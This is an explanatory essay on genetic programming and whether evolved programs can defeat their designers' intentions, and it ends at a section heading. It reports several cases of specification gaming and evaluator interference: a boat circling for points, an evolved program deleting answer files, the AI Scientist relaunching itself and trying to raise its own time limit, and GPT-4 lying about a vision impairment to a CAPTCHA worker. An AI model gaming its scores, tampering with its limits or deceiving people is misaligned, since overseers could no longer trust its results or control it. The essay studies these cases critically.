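# Can evolved programs escape their designers' intentions?

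## How programs are evolved, and what it means to escape an intention

Genetic programming produces computer programs by breeding them instead of writing them. A computer generates a population of random programs, runs and scores each one, and builds the next population from pieces of the programs that scored well. After enough rounds, the population often contains a program that does something useful. The method dates from the 1980s, and John Koza's books, published from 1992 on, established it as a field. Engineers have used it to fit curves to data, design electrical circuits and repair buggy software.

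The designer decides how to score programs and leaves the rest to the search. This makes the method useful when nobody knows what the solution should look like, but it also allows a program to earn a top score without doing what the designer wanted. Whether such a program has "escaped" its designer's intentions depends on the meaning of "escaped", which people use in at least four senses.

### The loop

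*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) sets out the whole procedure in seven lines of pseudocode. Before it can run, someone has to choose the parts that programs are built from. These are functions, such as + and ×, and terminals, which are the variables and constants that the functions act on. Most systems store a program as a tree, with functions at the branching points and terminals at the leaves. The program max(x + x, x + 3y), for instance, has max at the root, two + nodes below it, a × node under one of those, and x, y and 3 at the leaves.

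Representing programs as trees makes it safe to cut and paste parts of them. If every function takes and returns the same type of value, any branch can replace any other and the resulting program still runs. Designers handle the remaining exceptions by hand. For example, ordinary division crashes when the divisor is zero, so the usual "protected" division returns 1 in that case.

1. Generate a population of random trees, normally at least 500.
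2. Run every program, usually on many test inputs, and compute its score. The rule that gives each program its number is the fitness function. The code, simulator, model or person that does the running and scoring is the evaluator.
3. Select parents. The commonest method is a tournament, which draws a few programs at random and keeps the best of them. A mediocre program can still win a weak tournament, and this helps to keep some variety in the population.
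4. Make children. Crossover copies one parent, cuts off a random branch and grafts on a random branch from another parent. Mutation replaces a random branch with a freshly generated one. Traditionally crossover produces about 90% of the children and mutation about 1%, and unchanged copies of good programs make up the rest.
5. Return to step 2 with the children as the new population. Stop when some program scores well enough or the generations run out (ten to fifty is typical), and hand back the best program so far.

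In a toy run from the same book, the loop successfully evolves a program for the target x² + x + 1. The population is only four programs, and each program's score is its total error at 21 points between −1 and 1. The random starting programs are equivalent to x + 1, x² + 1, the constant 2, and x, with errors of 7.7, 11.0, 17.98 and 28.7. Crossover then replaces one x leaf in the tree for x² + 1, which is 1 + (x × x), with the branch x + 1. The child, 1 + ((x + 1) × x), equals the target, so its error is zero and the run stops. Real runs are far messier and aren't guaranteed to find an exact answer.

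No step in this loop checks whether a program is sensible. Selection depends on the score alone, which is why Poli and colleagues call the fitness measure the "primary (and often sole) mechanism" for stating a problem's requirements. *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a tutorial from Koza's company, gives the measure's purpose as "to specify what the human wants", but a particular fitness function may not achieve this.

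Newer systems keep the loop but use a language model to write the variations. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in which the model writes and rewrites candidate programs and an automated evaluator scores them. The edits draw on what the model learned from human text and code, so they are much better informed than random grafts, but which candidates survive still depends on the score.

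Some evolving systems have no explicit fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes artificial-life experiments in which programs copy themselves and compete for processor time or memory. Programs that copy themselves successfully persist. Researchers mostly build these systems to study evolution, not to perform a particular task.

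### Two tests for x² + x

Suppose a designer wants a program that computes x² + x, but tests candidates only at x = 0 and x = 1, where the right answers are 0 and 2. The score of a program p is its total error on the two tests,

E(p) = |p(0) − 0| + |p(1) − 2|,

and zero is perfect. The search has one terminal, x, and three functions, +, − and ×. A small random population might contain the first four programs below. The fifth is the one the designer wants.

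| Program | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 | Error | Output at x = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x − x | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| x × x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| x + x | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| (x × x) + x | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The program x + x, or 2x, already has a perfect score, so the run stops and returns it before any breeding. At x = 3 the program outputs 6, but the designer wanted 12.

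One in three random two-leaf trees built from these materials is x + x, while the intended program needs a bigger tree, so bad luck has little to do with this result. Searching for longer would not help much either. Crossover could replace a leaf of x + x with x × x and so produce the intended program, but both programs would have zero error, so selection would not favor the right one. The two programs differ by x² − x, or x(x − 1), which is zero only at 0 and 1, the two points the designer happened to test. Infinitely many other functions also get a perfect score, because adding any multiple of x(x − 1) to x² + x leaves its values at those points unchanged.

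A third test at x = 3 rules out 2x but not x³ − 3x² + 4x, which passes all three tests but gives 4 instead of 6 at x = 2. With 21 test points, as in the textbook run, a wrong polynomial would need degree 21 or more to pass them all, and a small search is very unlikely to find one. The designer could also allow only polynomials of degree two or less, in which case three tests are enough to determine the answer.

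The example has an intention, a specification and a resulting program. The intention is what the designer wanted, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Here, that is x² + x for every x. The specification is what the designer wrote down, which is the two tests, the scoring rule and the permitted functions. The program found was 2x. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same division for machine learning in general, between the task the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does.

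Distinguishing between these lets us say what went wrong. If the search had stopped at x × x, with an error of 1, the search itself would have failed. Instead it returned 2x, which meets the specification perfectly, so the failure is that the specification does not match the intention. An exploit is a way of scoring well that does not serve the intention. Finding and using exploits is called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the usual term is reward hacking. Both terms suggest cunning, which 2x does not have.

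### Four things "escape" can mean

Sometimes "escape" means only that a program did something nobody predicted. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. Such a surprise can be entirely welcome. In one of their cases, evolved programs had to follow a trail of nutrients but had no sensor for the trail's end. The experimenters expected even the best program to overshoot by a step and take a small penalty, but one evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end.

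The physicist Mario Krenn gave Dharna and colleagues a more striking example. Krenn had written a program that searched for quantum-optics experiments by assembling simulated laboratory parts. He assumed that the available parts could produce entanglement (a kind of correlation between particles of light) with at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later, the program had found a set-up that produced 10. It had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know, and the physics was sound. The program escaped Krenn's prediction, but it still served its purpose, did not tamper with the simulator and stayed under his control.

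A program can also score highly without serving its designers' purpose. OpenAI researchers trained a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the in-game score as its reward. The boat found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players but did not finish the race. The system exploited the game's scoring rules without altering them or the game's code, and it had no independence from the people running it. The result surprised the researchers, but it would be an exploit even without the surprise, since anyone who repeats the experiment today knows what to look for and the circling still misses the purpose. The 2x program shows this more clearly, because a designer can work out by hand, before the search begins, that it will pass.

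A program interferes with the evaluator when it changes the machinery that runs, limits or scores it. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system from Sakana AI and two universities, uses language models to write and run machine-learning experiments, and its developers gave it a two-hour limit for running code. In one run it edited its script to relaunch itself, and the script kept doing so until it crashed. This interference achieved nothing, not even a good score. In another run its experiments hit the time limit, and it tried to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. Had that worked, the extra time might have produced the experiment the researchers wanted, so interference does not always defeat the designers' purpose. Interference can also be anticipated, as when a security tester leaves a score file unprotected to see whether programs overwrite it.

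The last sense is independence from people, where a program keeps going without their help or beyond their control. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could copy itself onto new servers and obtain the money to pay for them. At one point the model needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and it answered that it had a vision impairment. Early press reports treated this as a sign of autonomy. Dharna and colleagues point out how much of the work people did. Researchers suggested hiring a worker, supplied the account, and clicked and typed on the model's behalf. The false excuse came from the model, but the testers concluded that GPT-4 could not replicate on its own. (That is a result about one model in 2023, and it settles nothing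 about later ones.)

Independence can also occur without any of the other three. If a weather satellite's command receiver failed, nobody could redirect it, but it would still take the pictures it was built to take, on the predicted schedule, and it would have no evaluator to interfere with.

Several senses of escape can apply at once. In a program-repair experiment that Lehman and colleagues report, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers held in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the test code then gave perfect scores to it and its peers. The program surprised the researchers, missed their purpose and interfered with the evaluator, but it did not become independent of them, and they stopped the behavior by changing the rules of the search. Arguments about escape tend to go wrong when people confuse these senses. One person offers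 a startling program as proof of danger and another answers that somebody can still switch the computer off, when both are right about different senses of escape.

### Three kinds of dependence

"Independence from people" is itself too coarse, because a machine can depend on people in more than one way.

- Dependence of origin: people built the machine, or started the process that produced it.
- Dependence of steering: people can still direct, correct or stop it.
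- Dependence of upkeep: it cannot keep running unless people supply things such as power, parts or repairs.

A program evolving on a laboratory computer depends on people for its steering, upkeep and origin. The satellite with the dead receiver can no longer be steered and may need no upkeep for years, but it still owes its origin to people.

### Where people disagree

Some people hold that a machine does only what its design and its scoring rule make it do, even when machines build other machines, so it makes no sense to speak of escape. Others hold that a program can defeat its designer's purpose by carrying out its specification exactly. To prevent this, some would patch the score, learn it from human judgements, or let it evolve along with the programs. Others focus on how people use the results. They argue that an exploit is just a wrong answer if the evolved program is only a tool that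 returns an answer for someone to check.

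## The case that a machine does only what it was designed to do

The view that machines cannot escape their designers' intentions is a century older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace translated an article about the Analytical Engine and added long notes. The engine was a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the last note, Lovelace warned readers against "exaggerated ideas" of its powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

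She meant that people had to know which operations to order, not that they had to know the answers in advance. The same note explains how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many mathematical formulas. Twenty-five operation cards, each for one arithmetic operation, would be enough to compute as many of the numbers as anyone wanted, because the engine could reuse the cards and feed earlier results into later rounds. Lovelace also hoped the engine would clear up errors in astronomy, where different people's calculations of about 295 coefficients for the moon's motion agreed exactly on only 101.

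Genetic programming fits this description only in part. The designer knows every operation in the search, but not those in the program it will return. Lovelace considered inventing formulae arbitrarily and setting the engine to work on them, which is similar to how an evolutionary run begins. She thought this would hardly be more than "a kind of philosophical amusement". Evolution adds a rule for keeping the best results, which makes the exercise useful.

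### Samuel's genie and Fish's bugs

The best-known modern statement of the view came out of a dispute in the journal *Science*. In May 1960, Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that learning machines could be "both effective and dangerous". Wiener, a mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied that September.

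In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine does not work by magic and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also specified. Samuel applied this even to machines that design other machines. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as computers.

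Samuel knew that a program could outdo its author, because he had written one that did. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes a program that learned to play better checkers than he could after only 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Samuel gave it the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features of the game that might matter. He did not tell it how much each feature should count, or even whether it was good or bad. So when he wrote that nothing comes out which has not been put in, he must have meant that the programmer puts in the rules by which the program acquires its skill, not the skill itself. A machine that beats its maker at checkers does not refute that claim.

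Samuel did not change his mind. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

The technology blogger Greg Fish applied the same view to evolved programs in 2011 on LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about advanced AI. Someone had written that neural networks and genetic algorithms (the family of methods that includes genetic programming) often don't do what they are told. Fish replied, in *All of GregFish's Comments + Replies*, that they do "precisely what they're told". Without a fitness function to determine what problem they are solving, he argued, "they just crash the computer". He blamed weird behavior on bugs, not on a decision by the machine to act independently. He had traced many bizarre problems to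 a bad loop, a bad index value or a missing symbol in a string.

The remark about crashing is wrong as stated. A search that chose parents at random would still run, though without direction, and the artificial-life systems that Lehman and colleagues describe have no explicit fitness function. But this does little to weaken Fish's main point, because in ordinary genetic programming a person chooses the fitness function that directs the search.

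Fish also took the danger seriously. He wrote that "any AI can get out of control", and he had blogged about how bugs could turn an army of machines against its owners. He thought the real disagreement was over how to manage the danger.

### Where the argument goes wrong

Lovelace, Samuel and Fish do not set out their reasoning in steps, but for evolved programs it can go like this:

1. Apart from hardware faults, a computer carries out the operations in its program and no others.
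2. People wrote the search program, chose the building blocks and chose the fitness function.
3. So everything an evolved program does results from what people put in.
4. A machine has no will of its own, so it cannot supply a rival purpose.
5. So any purpose that an evolved program serves is its designer's purpose, or derives from it.
6. So an evolved program cannot defeat its designer's intentions, unless something malfunctions or somebody has made a coding mistake.

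The first four steps are fairly safe. The random numbers that drive the search and the data the program receives also affect what it does, but people chose to allow both. Samuel's opponents don't need to show that the machine has a hidden will, and most of them never tried to.

The argument goes wrong in step 5, which moves from "caused by the design" to "in line with the designer's purpose". "Purpose" could mean the specification or the intention. Step 5 is roughly true if it means the specification, but then step 6 doesn't follow, because step 6 is about intentions. If it means the intention, step 6 follows, but nothing in the first four steps supports step 5. This gap is hard to see in Samuel's phrase "as specified in advance", which equates what programmers specify with what they intend.

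Showing that a machine has no will rules out rebellion, but a program can defeat its designer's purpose without rebelling. The search that returned 2x instead of x² + x is an example. The designer supplied every part of 2x, and no other will interfered, but 2x wasn't the program the designer wanted.

Samuel's defender can answer that the designer should have written better tests. That is true, but it replaces the original claim, that a program cannot defeat its designer's intentions, with the weaker claim that it will not do so if the designer specifies them correctly. The people who worry about exploits never denied the weaker claim.

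### Knowing the rules without knowing the result

Alan Turing (1950) had answered Lovelace a decade before Samuel and Wiener's dispute. One version of her objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection rested on a mistaken assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences.

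Elsewhere in the same article he gives the example of a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage, and when given a sixteen-figure number it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. The program's instructions nevertheless fixed every output.

However, surprise alone is only weak evidence against the dependence view, because Samuel could accept that programmers often fail to foresee what their own instructions will do. Some surprises are also welcome, as Krenn's optics experiment was. Turing's reply does show that writing the rules doesn't mean knowing what will happen, and people who find the dependence view reassuring often assume that it does.

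Turing also proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, a process he compared to evolution. The machine's structure corresponded to hereditary material, changes to it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas people doing ordinary computing try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given the teacher's ignorance, he found it strange to say that the machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

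Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change are less fundamental than the ones that don't, and offered the United States Constitution as a parallel. A genetic programming system has the same two layers. The computer exactly follows search code that stays fixed, while the evolved programs change from one generation to the next and no person wrote their rules. Fish was right that the computer does what the search code tells it. The other forum member was also right, if "told" means that somebody decided how the final program should behave.

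Turing describes learning as a search for "a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher". He does not consider that behaviour can satisfy the teacher without being what the teacher wanted, as anyone who has taught a class knows.

### Choosing the sieve

Some defenders of the dependence view claim instead that a machine can never be better than its designer. An old argument for the existence of God relies on a similar idea, that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it. In a 1952 article, "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?", the psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby answered that a machine can outplay its designer if the designer lets it try random variations and select among them using information from its own experience. Part of the machine's design then comes from its environment.

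In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) replied to a critic's objection that a designer's device "can select only what he has made it to select" and so can do no more than its designer. He wrote that medieval engineers must often have made a similar argument about power. They would have said that a machine worked by a man cannot put out more work than he puts in, so no machine could ever amplify a man's strength. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can drive a whole factory without breaking any law of physics, because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal.

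Ashby thought that selection could also work in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil without the gardener picking out any of them. The amount of selection at each stage can be measured. Picking one item from N equally likely ones is a selection of log₂ N bits. If Ashby knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green, he makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The secretary therefore does far more selecting than Ashby, although both select the same plumber.

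Ashby had also built a machine that worked this way, the Homeostat. It had four boxes that acted on one another electrically. Its goal was to bring four needles to rest at their central positions. If a bystander upset the settings, the machine tried new ones until the needles settled. It drew the new settings from about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Ashby had chosen the goal without foreseeing which combination would achieve it.

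This is a good answer to the claim that a machine cannot outdo its designer, and genetic programming also relies on random variation and a test. (Whether the machine adds information not already in the test is a separate dispute.) But it doesn't show that a machine can escape its designer's intentions. In both of Ashby's examples, the second stage of selection serves the purpose of the first. The secretary finds the plumber Ashby wanted, and the needles end up where he wanted them.

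Ashby also imagined asking a machine to find an organization of society that was stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week, and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. He meant to illustrate selection, not to propose a serious policy. But forced labour and a permanent curfew might satisfy all three conditions, as long as the labourers were paid. Ashby's amplifier strengthens selection without improving the conditions it selects for. If a machine can search through far more possibilities than its designer, it can also find far more solutions that meet the conditions but that the designer would hate.

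### Wiener's bottle factory

The most direct reply to step 5 is in Wiener's article. It begins by separating two ideas that he thought the public confused. The first is that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People often take this to mean the second, that a machine must remain under human control, so that somebody can step in at any time and change what it does. The first idea is about where a machine's output originates and the second is about whether people can steer the machine, and Wiener saw that the second does not follow from the first.

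Wiener conceded that people might eventually make sense of everything a machine does, but possibly not until long after it had finished its task. To stop a machine in time, people need to know that something is going wrong and have the means to stop it. Wiener compared lacking that knowledge to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but no longer send signals about their position, so the patient cannot stand up.

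Wiener was less convincing about checkers. Learning programs like Samuel's reviewed past games and changed how much weight they gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That seems too strong. Samuel could no longer predict his program's moves or beat it, but he had lost little other control. It played good checkers, as he had wanted, and he could have turned it off whenever he liked.

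Wiener imagined an owner who programs an automatic bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory makes bottles as instructed, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge unsellable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Similarly, a machine that trained for war on a badly scored war game might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing the nation's survival. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere effectively once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

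Wiener's warning does not depend on machines having a will, so Samuel's answer that a machine is not a genie does not address it. Besides mentioning genies, Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. The story only requires the paw to grant the wish literally, and computers carry out their instructions literally.

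Wiener's warning holds only if people cannot step in soon enough. If the owner checked the warehouse every Friday, the factory would waste at most a week's bottles.

### Does it help to call it a bug?

Half a century later, Fish and his critics discussed the same issue on LessWrong. A member called TheOtherDave asked why it was helpful to know that a machine does only what it has been told to do, "if I can't know what I'm telling it to do". TheOtherDave gave the example of a programmer whose stupid mistake causes a program to wipe the hard disk, and agreed that the programmer had told it to and that no free will or magic was involved. Reading the source code afterwards might show exactly why it happened, but the files would still be gone. Fish agreed that none of this was reassuring.

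Fish's other argument was that this sort of thing is just a bug. He defined a bug as a case in which a computer does something it isn't supposed to do "and handles its data incorrectly". The program 2x meets the first condition, since the designer wanted x² + x, but not the second. Given 3, it returns 6, which is correct for a program that doubles its input.

Turing had drawn a similar distinction in 1950, between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output, so a machine in perfect working order can make one by typing "0 = 1". Samuel's exception for malfunctions covers only errors of functioning, but most exploits are errors of conclusion, as when the output 6 is wrong only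 because someone wanted the value of x² + x.

Suppose, then, that "bug" covers anything the designer did not want. Every exploit is now a bug by definition, but this tells us nothing about how common exploits are, or whether anyone can find them before they do harm. It also makes very different faults look alike:

| Case | What went wrong | What would fix it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program that deleted the answer files | The test code gave perfect scores when the files were missing | Correct the test code and protect the files |
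| The boat that circled in CoastRunners | The researchers used the game's score to stand for racing well | Choose a different measure |
| 2x in place of x² + x | The designer tested too few points | Add tests, or restrict which programs are allowed |

The first case resembles the bad loops and missing symbols that Fish was used to. A programmer can find the faulty line, compare it with what it was meant to do, and correct it. The other two cases may have no faulty line. The game counted points as its makers intended, and the two tests for x² + x were both correct. The fault was in the choice of what to measure, and a debugger can't find that unless somebody can say what they wanted.

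JoshuaZ, another member of the forum, objected that "bug" is only a label. Evolution shaped human desires because they led to reproduction, and people now use contraception to satisfy those desires without reproducing. He asked whether this was human initiative or a bug. Fish first answered that contraception mostly delays having children. When JoshuaZ pressed him about people who never want any, Fish conceded that one evolved desire overriding another would be a bug. In this sense, even the deliberate choices of intelligent people can be bugs. Calling a behavior a bug therefore cannot establish that a system lacks intelligence or initiative, which was part of what Fish wanted to show.

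Fish proposed putting in a boundary to stop a machine from doing something unwanted, and gave a few lines of Java for a method that adds two numbers but refuses if both are even. This works because "both numbers are even" is easy to state exactly and to check, unlike "do not score well in a way I would object to." A designer who could write that second rule in code could have put it in the fitness function. Boundaries are still worth having where the unwanted act is easy to describe, such as deleting a particular file. But they work only if the program cannot change them, and the AI Scientist tried to raise its own time limit.

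A member called Perplexed suggested that the two sides were picturing different machines. Fish seemed to have in mind an ordinary computer that follows detailed instructions and uses a library of proven algorithms, while his critics were thinking of something like a huge neural network with little built in beyond some general guidance. I think this explains much of the disagreement. It makes sense to look for the wrong step in an ordinary program because somebody wrote each one, but in genetic programming people write the test and the search generates the steps. TheOtherDave asked Fish about code that generates new code in response to whatever situations arise, which is nearly all that genetic programming does, and Fish replied that "it really shouldn't be doing that".

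### What the dependence view gets right

Samuel and Fish were right that we can explain what evolved programs do without a mysterious will. Researchers can fully explain why the boat in CoastRunners circled instead of racing by pointing to the scoring rule and the training, and saying that it "wanted" to cheat would add nothing. Wiener made much the same point in 1952, in a passage that Samuel later quoted, when he wrote that the dangers of machines were not those of an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel took this as a sign of how relaxed Wiener had been then. But a machine that embodies its designers' stupidities and works much faster than they do could still be dangerous.

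On this view, a designer also can't simply blame an evolved program for the harm it does, because everything in the program traces back to people's choices. TheOtherDave accepted this in the case of the wiped disk, where the programmer had written the bug. Responsibility is harder to assign when the program evolved, because one person may write the simulator, another the fitness function, and a third may decide to use the result. None of them wrote the program that did the harm, and perhaps none could have predicted what it would do.

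A designer might have an excuse for failing to foresee a particular exploit, but has less of an excuse for failing to foresee that one was possible, at least now that so many people have reported them. A designer who uses an evolved program without checking it may be to blame for that decision, even if the exploit was a complete surprise.

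## The argument that the score already contains the answer

In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), the philosopher William Dembski and the electrical engineer Robert Marks give a mathematical version of Samuel's remark that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in. They argue that evolutionary search creates no information. When a search solves a hard problem, they write, the information it needed "results from the action of the programmer".

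Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. Mind Matters (2025), a website sympathetic to that view, describes how he uses the argument against Darwinian evolution. Everyone agrees that evolved programs have a designer, who wrote the fitness function, so the dispute is over whether writing that function amounts to supplying the answer.

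### No free lunch

The argument starts from a theorem that Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. In words, all search methods do equally well when we average over every possible scoring function, so none of them beats picking candidates at random. In symbols, for any two methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂).

Here f is a scoring function, which gives each candidate in a finite set one of a finite number of scores. The method has tried m different candidates, d is the list of scores they received, and P is the probability of getting that list. The sum runs over every possible f and counts each one equally, which is the theorem's averaging assumption.

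A small example illustrates the theorem. Suppose there are only three programs, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1. There are then 2³ = 8 possible scoring functions. If a search tries A and it scores 1, four of those functions remain. B scores 1 in two of the four, and so does C. A's score therefore doesn't help the search choose between B and C, even if B is almost identical to A and C is nothing like it.

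Dembski and Marks conclude that a search can reliably beat chance only if it uses information about the particular problem, and they then try to measure how much information it uses.

### Counting the bits

Call the set of acceptable candidates the target. Let p be the chance that blind search hits the target, and q the chance that the assisted search does. Active information is

I₊ = log₂(q/p).

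Help that doubles the chance of success is worth one bit. For example, a lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9, has 100,000 combinations. Someone who learns that every digit is even has only 5⁵ = 3,125 left to try. This multiplies the chance of a correct guess by 32, or 2⁵, so the hint is worth five bits. Useless help is worth zero bits, and misleading help has a negative value because it makes the chance of success with help, q, smaller than the chance without it, p.

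Their best-known example is the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which Richard Dawkins had used to illustrate cumulative selection. It has 28 characters, counting spaces, and each could be any of 27 symbols. One blind guess succeeds with probability p = 27⁻²⁸, or about 1 in 10⁴⁰. The difficulty in bits is

−log₂ p = 28 × log₂ 27 ≈ 28 × 4.755 ≈ 133.

A search that was certain to produce the phrase (q = 1) would have 133 bits of active information.

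Dembski and Marks also consider a search that locks each correct letter in place and guesses again at the rest. After Q rounds, its chance of having the whole phrase is (1 − (26/27)^Q)²⁸, which is about 52% after 100 rounds. A hundred blind guesses at the whole phrase would have a chance of about 8 × 10⁻³⁹, so the locking contributes about 126 bits. In this case the score does contain the answer, because the program stores the phrase and compares every guess with it, letter by letter.

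Dembski and Marks (2010) argue in *The Search for a Search* that looking for a good search without knowing the answer only moves the difficulty up a level. Felsenstein and English (2015), two critics, explain the later version of the theorem in *Fitness surfaces and searches*. That version treats a search as just a list of the chances of ending at each candidate. The chance of hitting the target, averaged evenly over all such lists, is p. So at most a fraction p/q of searches can have a chance of q or better, since a larger fraction would by itself raise the average above p. Good searches are therefore rare, and picking one blindly is at least as hard as the original problem. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) contains a similar result, in which at most 1 in 2ᵇ of the possible search strategies gains b bits, or 1 in 1,024 for a ten-bit advantage.

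### Real problems have structure

The mathematics is sound, but Wolpert and Macready's averages include an enormous number of problems that nobody faces. In most of the scoring functions they average over, similar candidates have unrelated scores. They acknowledged that the problems practitioners face are not spread evenly over all the possibilities, but added that a problem's structure justifies choosing a particular algorithm only if somebody knows about the structure and builds it into the algorithm.

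McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, replies that an algorithm's performance does not depend on what its user knows. He also explains a sharper version of the theorem, which gives the exact condition under which it applies. All methods perform equally well on average over a set of problems, with each problem counted equally, if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates always gives a problem that is also in the set.

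Genetic programming fails this condition. The programs x + x and 2 × x always produce the same output, so any test of outputs must give them the same score. Shuffling the scores could give one a perfect score and the other a terrible one, which no set of data points could do. Poli, Graff and McPhee (2009) proved in *Free lunches for function and program induction* that there is a free lunch for methods of this kind, meaning that some are better than others. A search can therefore beat chance, but the proof doesn't guarantee that any particular one will.

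Felsenstein and English make a related objection to the search for a search. The pool of all possible searches includes ones that ignore fitness and even ones that favor the worst candidates, so any process that favors fitter candidates is already unusual. Their example is a creature with a DNA sequence of 1,000 bases that checks all 3,000 single-base changes and adopts the best one. After one step, it is about 3,001 times as likely to have reached the fittest sequence as a single random draw.

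But the creature has examined 3,001 sequences, and 3,001 different blind guesses would do just as well. The large gain comes from smoothness, meaning that similar sequences tend to have similar fitness. On the smoothest possible surface, the creature could start from any of about 10¹⁰⁷ sequences and reach the best one within 49 steps. It would examine fewer than 150,000 sequences on the way, and no blind search could come close to that.

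Felsenstein and English think ordinary physics makes biological fitness fairly smooth, because most things interact only weakly with distant things. The designer of an evolutionary run has more influence than that reply allows, since the choice of building blocks and score affects how smooth the search will be. But an engineer who evolves circuits in a simulator doesn't invent the laws of electricity, which also affect the search.

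### A test is not an answer

The physicist Dave Thomas's *Target?* (2006) describes a program with no stored phrase. The program evolved solutions to the Steiner problem, which is to connect a given set of points with straight lines of the shortest total length. A designer can measure the length of any proposed network without knowing which network is shortest. Thomas challenged anyone who thought the answer was hidden in the fitness test to "identify the precise code snippet". *Memo to physicist David Thomas*, a post on a blog supporting intelligent design, reprinted the challenge.

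Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2012), in *Climbing the Steiner Tree*, answered that the algorithm succeeded by using several sources of information from "the programmer's prior knowledge". A participant in a 2025 forum discussion, *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, accepted that the code showed signs of being tweaked to work better. But the tweaks were the same for every set of points, while a stored answer would have to change with the points, because the shortest network depends on where they are. Roy, who started the discussion, asked how programmers could smuggle in something they don't know, and recalled that one critic had the code and still failed to find the solution the program found.

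Much of this disagreement comes from the word "contains". The points and the rule about length determine the shortest network, just as the rules of arithmetic determine the millionth prime number. The score contains the answer in that sense, but somebody still has to work it out, which was Turing's point against Lovelace.

Information can also arrive while the search is running. Mind Matters itself summarizes the principle as requiring a system to "contain, or have access to, the information needed", and "access" is broad enough to include this. Gyges explains in *Counting Arguments and AI* that in biology, mutation adds noise in each generation and selection removes some of it, which adds information about what survives. Dembski and Marks agree that selection brings in information, and compare it to the children's game in which a player hunting for a hidden object hears "warmer" or "colder".

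In one model, a program has to match a hidden string of 131 bits. It flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change only if the score improves. Starting with every bit wrong, it tries about 715 flips on average before it matches the string. The evaluator therefore supplies the information slowly during the run, at about 0.18 bits per flip.

If the evaluator is a stored string, the programmer put the information there, but if it is a physics simulator or a set of measurements, much of the information comes from the world. Krenn's program used a simulator he had set up to find an optical technique he did not know. Dembski and Marks could still credit Krenn, because he connected the search to the simulator, but they could not say that he had supplied the answer.

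### Endless novelty and quick hacks

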